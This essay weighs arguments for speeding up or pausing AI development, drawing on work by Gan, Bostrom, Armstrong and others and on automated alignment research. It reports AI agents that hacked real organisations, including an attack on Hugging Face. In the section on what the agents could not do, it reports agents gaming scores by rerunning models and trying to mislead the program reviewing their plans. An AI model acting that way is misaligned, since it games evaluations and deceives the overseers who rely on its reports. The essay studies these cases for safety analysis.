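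Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with AI capabilities. One outside investigator thought the July attack might be the last clear warning before something much worse, because later agents could cover their tracks better. If that is right, the clearest warnings come from models like those of 2026, and developers should want to learn as much as they can from those models before moving on to later ones.

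### Small steps or more speed?

The main objection to using warnings as an argument for speed is that slower progress passes through the same weak systems, with more time between them. Suppose the first model able to cause irreversible harm comes two generations after the one that attacked Hugging Face. People would have six months to use the warning if each generation takes three months, and two years if each takes a year. That difference matters for legislation such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which has already spent four months in committee.

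A defender of speed can answer that people act only after something frightening happens, so it is better for that to happen early. This is partly true, as Lieu and Moran introduced their bill only after the attack. But faster progress also brings forward the model that can do irreversible harm and shortens the time between the warning and that model, so the earlier warning is not worth more.

The better answer is that an overhang could let developers skip steps. Suppose each generation of models uses four times as much compute as the last, and companies build up sixteen times their previous compute during a long pause. When the pause ends, a company could train a model two generations ahead without ever seeing the failures of the generation in between. Approximate continuity would offer little protection, because it applies only when compute and other inputs grow gradually.

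Even after such a pause, a company could train and study the intermediate model first, or regulators could require it to do so. The intermediate run would need only a quarter of the larger run's compute, so skipping it would mainly save the company time.

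## Is a month of safety research worth more later than now?

Some supporters of faster progress would give up a year of safety research now for a few extra months of it just before AI becomes dangerous. By then, researchers could study much stronger models that more closely resemble the dangerous ones, and could observe problems that people today can only guess at. There would probably be more researchers too, since the field grows as AI attracts money and attention. AI systems could also do much of the research.

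Help from AI may matter most, because a company with enough chips can run thousands of artificial researchers at once. Defenders hope each generation of models will help align the next. They think this is realistic because checking alignment research is easier than producing it, and because an AI can be good at such research without being good at everything. An outside writer, in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, summed up part of Anthropic's strategy in 2025 as a race to build roughly human-level AI that can help with this work.

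### Trading early months for late ones

The argument has two premises: that late months are more productive, and that moving fast now really provides more of them. Suppose one late month is worth p early months, and each early month we give up buys r late months. The trade pays if

p × r > 1

One participant in the 2023 debate guessed that for every month of safety research we lose now by speeding up, we get half a month back later. At that rate, the trade is worthwhile only if a late month is worth more than two early ones. If we get no time back, the trade can't be worthwhile, however valuable late months are.

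In the invented example below, researchers have 36 early months and 12 late ones before AI becomes too dangerous to experiment on. A burst of faster AI progress uses up 12 of the early months. The last two columns give the value of all the remaining time, counted in early months.

| Effect of the burst on the late period | Late months left | Total if a late month is worth 1.5 | Total if a late month is worth 4 |
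|---|---|---|---|
| No burst | 12 | 54 | 84 |
| Six months longer | 18 | 51 | 96 |
| No change | 12 | 42 | 72 |
| Three months shorter | 9 | 37.5 | 60 |

The burst helps in only one case, where late months are worth four times as much and there are six more of them. If late months have the lower value, even six more don't make up for the loss.

Altman argues that faster progress now uses up spare compute, which slows progress later and leaves more time for safety research when AI is more advanced. Events since 2023 give this little support, because rapid progress attracted money for more chips and AI began to speed up AI research. If that continues, hurrying now could leave less time for that later research.

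A more direct way to get more time for safety research late in AI development is to slow down at that stage, as Bostrom does when he advises moving quickly and then pausing. But people who can slow down later can do so without hurrying first, so hurrying helps them only if it makes the slowdown longer or easier to arrange, for example because fewer companies would have to agree to it.

### What AI researchers could do in 2026

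There is better evidence that late months are more productive, and much of it comes from Anthropic. In April, the company's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested whether models could speed up alignment research as they already speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

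A broader test followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (obeying a disguised harmful request). For each behaviour, they picked a small, freely available model with plenty of room to improve.

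Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their findings on a forum so they could build on one another's methods. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

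Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it closed. They combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. With two tests, for example, closing 90 percent of one gap and 10 percent of the other gives a score of 30 percent, compared with 50 percent for an ordinary average, so an agent could not do well by fixing a single test.

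According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas in total. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and it took the agents an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

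The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and because the scores are noisy, the best one is partly luck. Anthropic also reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception while people closed 20 percent, but the figure for people is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. These results suggest that agents can cheaply produce many decent methods for a problem with a clear score. It is less clear that they are better researchers than people who have time to experiment.

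Another experiment came closer to the plan of using each generation to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. However, the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. If capability starts to rise quickly, the plan may have to work across much larger differences.

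### What the agents could not do

An agent can improve a score only if someone has already found the problem and built a test for it. Anthropic investigated the incidents in which its models had hacked real organisations, and reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but before then automated researchers would have had no score to improve.

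Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. This omission is serious because OpenAI partly blamed such training for the attack on Hugging Face. Their check for damaged abilities was fairly loose. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the samples were too small for these falls to disqualify a method.

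A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases an agent reran the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. In another study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, which is worrying for a plan that relies on large teams of AI agents to do research.

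Even if AI makes safety research much faster, it may speed up capability research more. Chen and colleagues worry about this because capability researchers get quicker feedback, whereas some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. In Gan's scenario, capability research becomes ten times as fast for the same compute by the end of the dangerous period. If safety research became five times as fast, a late month would produce five times as much safety research as an early one, but each advance in capability would come with only half as much safety research as before.

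### If today's models are worth studying

Amodei (2026) thinks time for safety research has already become much more valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

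Unlike the people who want more speed, he argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because there is now so much to learn. This is the main objection to giving up early months of safety research for later ones. That trade made some sense while models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but once models are good enough to study, the same argument favours slowing down.

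Whether to give up a month of safety research now for more time later depends on how quickly the value of a month is still rising. The prospect of better models next year isn't enough, because a defender of speed could give that reason every year and never slow down. Suppose a month of research was worth 1 in 2023, is worth 10 now and will be worth 12 in a year, and that each month we give up gets us half a month later. Giving up a month in 2023 for half a month now was worthwhile, since it lost 1 and gained 5, but giving up a month now for half a month next year would lose 10 and gain 6.

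These values are invented, and Amodei offers no measurements. He runs a company that sells the models he considers instructive, though here his argument favors selling the next one later. His argument also assumes that more work of the present kind will solve the problem. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that competent engineering and moderate caution will be enough for much stronger AI. If Mowshowitz is right, a year of improving test scores might do little to prevent a catastrophe, whether that year comes early or late.

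### How much research is enough?

A regulator might want to promise both that AI will never exceed a certain level of danger and that safety rules will not delay it long enough for a foreign rival to catch up. Gan calculates how productive safety research must be for the regulator to keep both promises.

He caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for three frontier companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. He also requires that no level of capability arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed, so the company has at most 30 months to get through it.

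Without any safety research, merely operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling, and a 57-fold cut takes about 5.8 halvings. If the company devotes all its compute to safety, and research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months. The company therefore needs at least

5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months

More compute would not shorten this by much. Full-speed companies in the scenario spend 5 percent of their compute on safety research, and raising the share to 100 percent makes them learn only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes that compute has diminishing returns and that some learning comes from watching models in use.

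If research is half as productive, the company needs twice as long. It needs 17.2 months at the assumed productivity and has 30, so the promises are incompatible if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed. No rule can make them compatible in that case, because the company would run out of time before it learned what it needs.

| Productivity, relative to Gan's assumption | Minimum months of research | Can the company keep both promises? |
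|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | Yes |
| 0.69 | 25 | Yes, but only just |
| 0.6 | 29 | Unknown |
| 0.5 | 34 | No |
| 0.25 | 69 | No |

The 57 percent figure is generous, since a company that spends all its compute on safety can't develop anything. Gan therefore also tests a plan that a company could carry out, in which it spends 12 months on safety research alone, then follows its original path a year late, with all its spare compute going to safety. This plan needs 69 percent of the assumed productivity. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, but customers get no service for 30 months. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan can neither find a plan that works nor rule one out.

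### When should a pause begin?

In Gan's basic scenario, a month of research is worth more early than late, even though researchers learn equally quickly throughout. He compares the benefit of waiting a month with its cost:

value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of spending the month with the current model. The formula assumes that the company later resumes the same path at the same pace. At the start, with the usual amount of safety research, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so waiting a month lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.117. Later, A is smaller because much of the danger has passed, and w is larger because the current model is more dangerous. From month 15.9 of the 18, waiting raises the cumulative hazard.

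Early knowledge is valuable in this calculation because it protects every later model. Waiting could be better if research became more productive as models improved, or if lessons from early models stopped working on stronger ones. The table gives Gan's results for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability compute to safety research. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in every row.

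| Research productivity at the end | Knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

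Rising productivity doesn't change the best date to start a pause if early lessons last. If productivity rises and half of those lessons are lost, the best date moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the risk by only about three more percentage points. Defenders of speed may expect productivity to rise much more than threefold. They would then presumably want a later pause, but they would also have to show that little of what researchers learn from today's models will apply to later ones.

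### Why a late pause is hard to get right

Research done during a pause protects later models, but it can't reduce the risk people faced before the pause. At full speed, the hazard in Gan's scenario passes his ceiling in month 13.1, so a company that pauses in month 15 has already spent almost two months above it. If one of its models escaped human control during that time, better research afterwards would come too late.

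A ceiling can also rule out an early pause. In the last row of the table, where research improves and early lessons fade, Gan finds that no 12-month pause of this kind can meet his original ceiling, and that an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months to do so. With a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8, because the knowledge from an earlier pause is too weak to protect the final models and the company breaks the limit before a later one begins.

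This leaves a regulator about ten weeks to act, around the time when capability rises fastest. The regulator would need to know how close the dangerous models were and be able to stop every company almost immediately. OpenAI took longer than ten weeks to connect the first message board its agents made in May with the attack in July. A plan to hurry now and pause at the most productive moment relies on people recognising that moment and acting within weeks.

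### What nobody has measured

All these calculations depend on safety productivity, which nobody has measured. Gan bases his figure on the AI Futures Project's judgement that requiring companies to demonstrate their models' safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He treats this rule as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce that drop, a month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 percent of the hazard from every later model.

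The result is sensitive to that judgement. If the AI Futures Project had said 60 percent instead of 40, the same formula would give a productivity just over 0.4 times Gan's figure, well below 0.57, and no policy could both stay under his ceiling and meet his deadline. Few people would claim to know whether 40 or 60 percent is closer to the truth.

Experiments like Anthropic's don't provide the missing number. Closing 85 percent of the deception gap in a small model measures its behavior on certain tests, and nobody knows how to convert that into a lower chance that a much stronger model escapes human control. Regulators may not need an exact figure, since ruling out very low productivity would make some promises possible. But even a lower bound requires a way to tell whether better test results make a catastrophe less likely.

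It is easier to study whether safety methods carry over to stronger models. The agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, which is mild evidence that early safety research stays useful. Researchers could test the same methods on each new generation of models, after the long training that Chen and colleagues left out. If the methods keep working, there is less reason to save safety research for later. If they fail, later months of research become more valuable, but developers will also know less about how to make the next model safe when it arrives.

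## Do deaths and dangers unrelated to AI favour an earlier date?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a year's delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths, and the benefits of the safety research done in that year would have to outweigh them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to work out when a delay would be justified.

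He counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He also leaves out questions he calls arcane, such as whether we live in a computer simulation. He had planned to work out which date would make existential catastrophe least likely, but postponed that to a later paper, which he may not write. His conclusions are therefore about the life expectancy of people now alive, and they can favour an earlier date even if hurrying makes catastrophe more likely.

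### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, in reply to some critics who liken it to playing Russian roulette with the whole species. A patient with severe heart disease is also in danger without the operation, but it can still make sense to wait a while if a better surgeon may soon be available.

His simplest model leaves out waiting and compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at 0.07 percent, about that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability P of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

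(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any P below 97 percent. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom has told a critic that this model isn't meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, and his later models add the option of waiting.

### When to stop waiting

In those models, P falls as safety research advances. Someone who waits a year gets one more year of ordinary life. They also have a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which costs them about 1,400 years if the launch would have succeeded. In return, each percentage point that safety research takes off P is worth about 14 years to them. Dividing everything by 1,400 gives a simple rule, which also follows from Bostrom's equations. Wait as long as

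yearly fall in P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

where m₁ is the 0.07 percent yearly chance of dying after a successful launch. Because m₁ is so small, the rule is roughly to wait as long as another year lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the chance of dying during that year. (If P is high, waiting costs less, because people who die in the meantime would probably have died in the launch anyway.)

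Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent. Suppose P starts at 50 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers P by about 5 points and does harm equivalent to 1.2 points, so it is worthwhile. After 9.4 years, P has fallen to 19 percent and another year's benefit and harm would both be 2 points, so this is the best time to launch. The table compares that date with two others.

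| Launch | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of dying before launch | Chance of living to see a successful launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 0% | 50% | 700 |
| In 9.4 years | 19% | 21% | 64% | 910 |
| In 30 years | 2% | 53% | 46% | 670 |

Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive would choose the last row. Bostrom's calculation favours the middle row, where the chance of extinction is about nine times as high, because over half of the people now alive would die during a 30-year wait. His argument is about safety in a different sense from the rest of this debate, since the aim is to lower each living person's chance of dying, even if that raises the chance that everyone dies.

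The best waiting time depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk. The next table gives some of Bostrom's results for different starting risks.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
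| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years for the 31-year case, but this looks like a mistake, since the formula in the appendix gives 31.) The waits are short when research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk, and also when it is very slow, because waiting barely lowers the risk. If research achieves nothing, launching at once is best for people now alive, even at a 95 percent risk.

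Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year is too high for short delays. He gets this figure by assuming that people with 40 years left on average have the same chance of dying every year, but most of them will die when they are old. The current rate is less than 0.8 percent a year, based on 170,000 deaths a day among about 8 billion people. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months at Bostrom's death rate. If people now alive were dying at 1 percent a year, it would be nearly nine years, and the risk would have fallen to about 8 percent by then.

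### Adding discounting and quality of life

Bostrom also tries different ways of valuing the extra years. The table shows how the best waiting time changes as he adds each one to those above it, again assuming the risk falls by a tenth each year.

| What the calculation includes | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
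| Discounting later years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after a successful launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means that people care less about a year of life the further off it is. It favours waiting because most of the benefit of superintelligence lies centuries ahead, while the risk of dying in the launch is immediate. The prospect of a better life after the launch favours hurrying. But with the same discounting and rate of safety progress, no improvement in life, however large, would justify launching at once if the risk were above 34 percent, because people would gain more by making the launch safer first.

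The last version of the calculation assumes that people are more reluctant to risk the life they have. Even so, if the risk starts at 50 percent or more, the best date comes when the risk is still about 21 percent. That figure drops to about 4 percent if safety research halves the risk every year.

### The old, the sick and the young

These averages cover people whose interests conflict. Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, so that waiting a year gains about 2 points. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying within the year would lose about 8 points by waiting, so they should want an immediate launch. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country is already as safe from ordinary death as Bostrom assumes superintelligence would make them, so a delay does not yet harm them on this measure.

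Many philosophers think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Many of them would die waiting for better odds. Poor people also tend to have fewer years left, even though the populations of poor countries are younger.

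Bostrom rejects the objection that someone who has reached 70 has already had a full life, which would give more weight to the young and favour a later date. He argues that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly when they bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He adds that old people often value more time very highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks younger people's concern for their elders roughly cancels this out.

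### Hurry first, then pause

In the model so far, safety research advances at a constant rate. In Bostrom's more detailed models, it speeds up once researchers have AGI to study and to help them, then slows down as they solve the easier problems. In one version, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for nearly four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year indefinitely.

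If the risk is 50 percent when AGI becomes possible, the fast period lowers it to 26 percent in 1.3 years. Another year would lower it by only about 1.3 more percentage points, so Bostrom puts the best date at the end of the fast period. For many starting risks, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

Hurrying to reach that productive period can also be worthwhile. Suppose AGI would normally take ten years, and the risk starts at 50 percent but safety research cuts it by 5 percent a year during that time. If people could choose when AGI arrived, Bostrom's best plan would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. His formulas imply the following chances.

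| Path | Launch | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that someone now alive sees a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in ten years, then a pause | In 11.3 years | 16% | 64% |
| AGI at once, then a pause | In 1.3 years | 26% | 72% |

In this example, hurrying makes catastrophe ten percentage points more likely but still helps the average living person, because the death rate is high. With a death rate of 1 percent a year, the slower path is better for living people too, giving them a 75 percent chance of seeing a successful launch, compared with 73 percent on the faster path.

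Bostrom bases his advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth" on results like these. The case for the pause is stronger than the case for hurrying, and he expects small changes to the length of the pause to matter more than equally small changes to the date of AGI. The date is also harder to choose, because it depends heavily on technical difficulty and competition.

He thinks the length of the pause should depend on tests. In another model, the risk is unknown at first and could be anywhere from 1 to 99 percent, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to the current risk. People launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In a version where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. Testing only helps if the people in charge are willing to delay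 when a system fails. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to time a last-minute pause. In *Import AI 445*, he remarks that critics might compare such a pause to catching a falling knife, since acting slightly too early or too late could be disastrous.

### People who are not born yet

Bostrom had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion by counting future people. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he showed that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. If humanity could last a billion years, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would add ten million years on average, far more than the few decades lost to a delay.

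The best date is much later even if people give future generations much less weight than that. One reader of the 2026 paper tested the case where people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the earlier example with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 19 to 6 percent.

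Bostrom has replied to such criticism by saying that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct, all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He also points out that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now. But someone can care much less about those people than about the living and still care a great deal whether humanity goes on. The paper's main results give no weight to that concern.

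Bostrom notes in a footnote that P can also stand for the expected share of people the launch kills. His models therefore treat a 19 percent chance of killing everyone as no worse than killing 19 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for centuries. This is a related difficulty, because the second option would horrify most people, and the first could also end humanity. Bostrom answers that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, which would be a reason to prefer the gamble, in which everyone shares the same fate.

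### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom accepts that living people would have less reason to hurry if medicine could extend their lives without superintelligence. He writes that if people became confident that treatments would slow ageing by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, since most of them would still be alive. He also recalculates the best pause on the assumption that deaths fall to 0.07 percent a year as soon as AGI becomes possible. With a 50 percent risk at that point, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, and to nearly 15 if people discount later years by only 1.5 percent a year.

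Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such treatments are, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. He replied that progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far. He saw some hope that AI short of superintelligence could speed it up, and took this as another reason why any pause should come as late as possible. The same hope could also be a reason to use existing AI for medical research while holding back superintelligence, which might save many of the people who would otherwise die during a delay.

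### How much safer would waiting make it?

The case for hurrying and then pausing relies on the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects after AGI, and his rates for it are assumptions. If research instead continued to reduce the risk by 5 percent a year, a pause of 1.3 years would lower a 50 percent risk to 47 percent rather than 26 percent.

Bostrom also assumes that a successful launch brings long and healthy lives to everyone now alive. For that to happen, the superintelligence must do what its developers intend, and whoever controls it must also share its benefits. Some readers add that death isn't the worst result, since powerful people might use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including such outcomes would give people now alive more reason to be cautious.

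### Häggström's objections

Häggström objects that Bostrom looks almost entirely at people's well-being and hardly at what they want. If ordinary people were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects that most would find the question absurd and few would answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. He regards it as paternalism to reply that people are confused about what they really want, and he cannot support that kind of paternalism when it may lead to everyone's death.

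Häggström also criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The conflict between old and young strengthens this objection, because a launch date that is best on average could impose a large risk on billions of young people who would gain by waiting, without their consent.

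Häggström calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom present reckless advice and then say it isn't his own. Bostrom has replied to similar complaints that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a theory without endorsing it. He also writes in the paper that its models don't by themselves support any particular policy. But the paper ends with memorable practical advice that is easy to repeat without the restriction to living people.

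### Pandemics, wars and other existential dangers

The argument that superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, does count future generations. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* judges this argument by comparing the risk from AI with all the other risks combined.

That is a useful first test, but the size of the AI risk isn't enough to settle the question, because what matters is how much a delay would reduce it. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), people choose when to deploy a superintelligent system that is itself dangerous but ends other dangers. The resulting rule is like Bostrom's, with b, the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, in place of the individual's death rate. Waiting makes humanity safer as long as

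yearly fall in P > b × (1 − P)

The best-known estimates of these dangers come from *The Precipice* (2020), in which Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. On his figures, the risks other than AI total about 7 percent a century, or less than 0.1 percent a year. Most of the AI risk estimates that Gan cites, which range from 5 to 75 percent, are higher.

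On Ord's figures, b is about a thirtieth of the death rate Bostrom uses. If the AI risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 31 years, by which time the AI risk is below 1 percent. Even if the other dangers were ten times as large as Ord thinks, the best wait would be about ten years. The other dangers would have to destroy humanity with a probability of about 2.6 percent a year, or over 90 percent a century, for an immediate launch to be best.

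All these figures are guesses, but the conclusion holds over a wide range of them. If the AI risk is 20 percent and Ord's estimates of the other risks are right, waiting makes humanity safer if it cuts the AI risk by more than about 0.3 percent of its current value each year. The other dangers therefore favour an earlier date only if safety research is almost useless, the AI risk is already very low, or those dangers are far greater than Ord thought. The calculation also assumes that superintelligence would end every other danger at once, which favours speed.

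The other dangers could grow as AI improves. Bostrom warns that systems just short of AGI might help more people make biological weapons or raise the chance of a major war. But faster AI progress would also bring those systems sooner, so this danger is a reason to keep the period between them and superintelligence short, not to begin it earlier.

Binder finds it surprisingly easy to justify an AI risk of a few percent as a rational gamble for humanity, but worries that selfish people would accept much higher risks. They fear their own deaths as well as humanity's, which is why Bostrom's models can favour launching at risks of 20 percent or higher. Binder therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a technique that cuts the risk from 60 to 30 percent could persuade a selfish developer to launch a system they would otherwise have held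 back.

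## Does speed keep the more careful developers ahead?

Suppose a careful company and a careless one are both trying to build AI that could escape human control. If the careful company slows down, the careless one gets there first. By staying ahead, the careful company can stop just before the dangerous point and use the months until its rival arrives to make its system safe. People make the same argument about countries, usually with the United States as the careful one and China as the careless one. They assume that someone will build powerful AI whatever any single developer does.

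The argument holds only if four things are true. The leading developer has to be more careful than its rivals, and going faster has to widen its lead. When the dangerous point comes, the leader has to use that lead to work on safety, even though this costs money and it may lose first place. Its rivals must also not speed up in response.

Even a lead that meets these conditions doesn't create extra time. If the careless company will reach the dangerous level in 24 months, the careful one can get there in 18 and wait for six, or it can take the full 24. Either way, it has 24 months for safety research before its rival arrives. Hurrying lets it spend the last six with a stronger model, which is useful if late research is worth more than early research. But by month 24, the leader still needs some way to protect people from its rival's system.

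### What a lead is worth

A lead can be valuable if the leader uses it to slow down. The table uses Gan's 18-month scenario and assumes that the leader waits at the start of the dangerous period, continues its usual safety research, and then follows its original path. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project, and the three- and six-month figures follow from his formulas.

| Months of lead spent | Chance of catastrophe |
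|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 6 | 57% |
| 12 | 40% |

If a general speedup cuts the leader's lead from six months to three, the loss of waiting time alone costs nine percentage points.

### A race between equally willing teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which teams can give up safety for speed. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

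A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows everyone's capabilities, the most capable one always wins. It is just careful enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting corners to overtake it. If Δ is its lead over the runner-up, its safety level is

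s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.6 means 40 percent. Halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the lead.

This supports the idea that a team with a comfortable lead can be careful. But all the teams in the model have the same values, so the winner is careful because of its lead, not its values. If every team's capability rises by the same amount, Δ and the risk stay the same.

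The next table shows the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when μ is 1, which means skill and corner-cutting matter about equally.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

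Extra teams make disaster more likely in all these cases, except that the effect can reverse if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. This gives some support to the view that AI should arrive while few companies are at the frontier. Information about capabilities also adds to the danger, because it gives a reason to take risks to a team that learns it is weak and to a leader that learns its rival is close behind.

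### Do rivals have to race?

In that model, each team chooses once and can't see what the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. Neither firm is in danger while both stay within what safety research can handle, but once the leader goes beyond that, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

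If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing by both is no longer stable, and the leader instead advances a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then stops until safety research or its rival catches up. It lets its lead shrink purely to protect its own profits. At intermediate levels of danger, both patterns are stable, so a firm may race only because it expects the other to.

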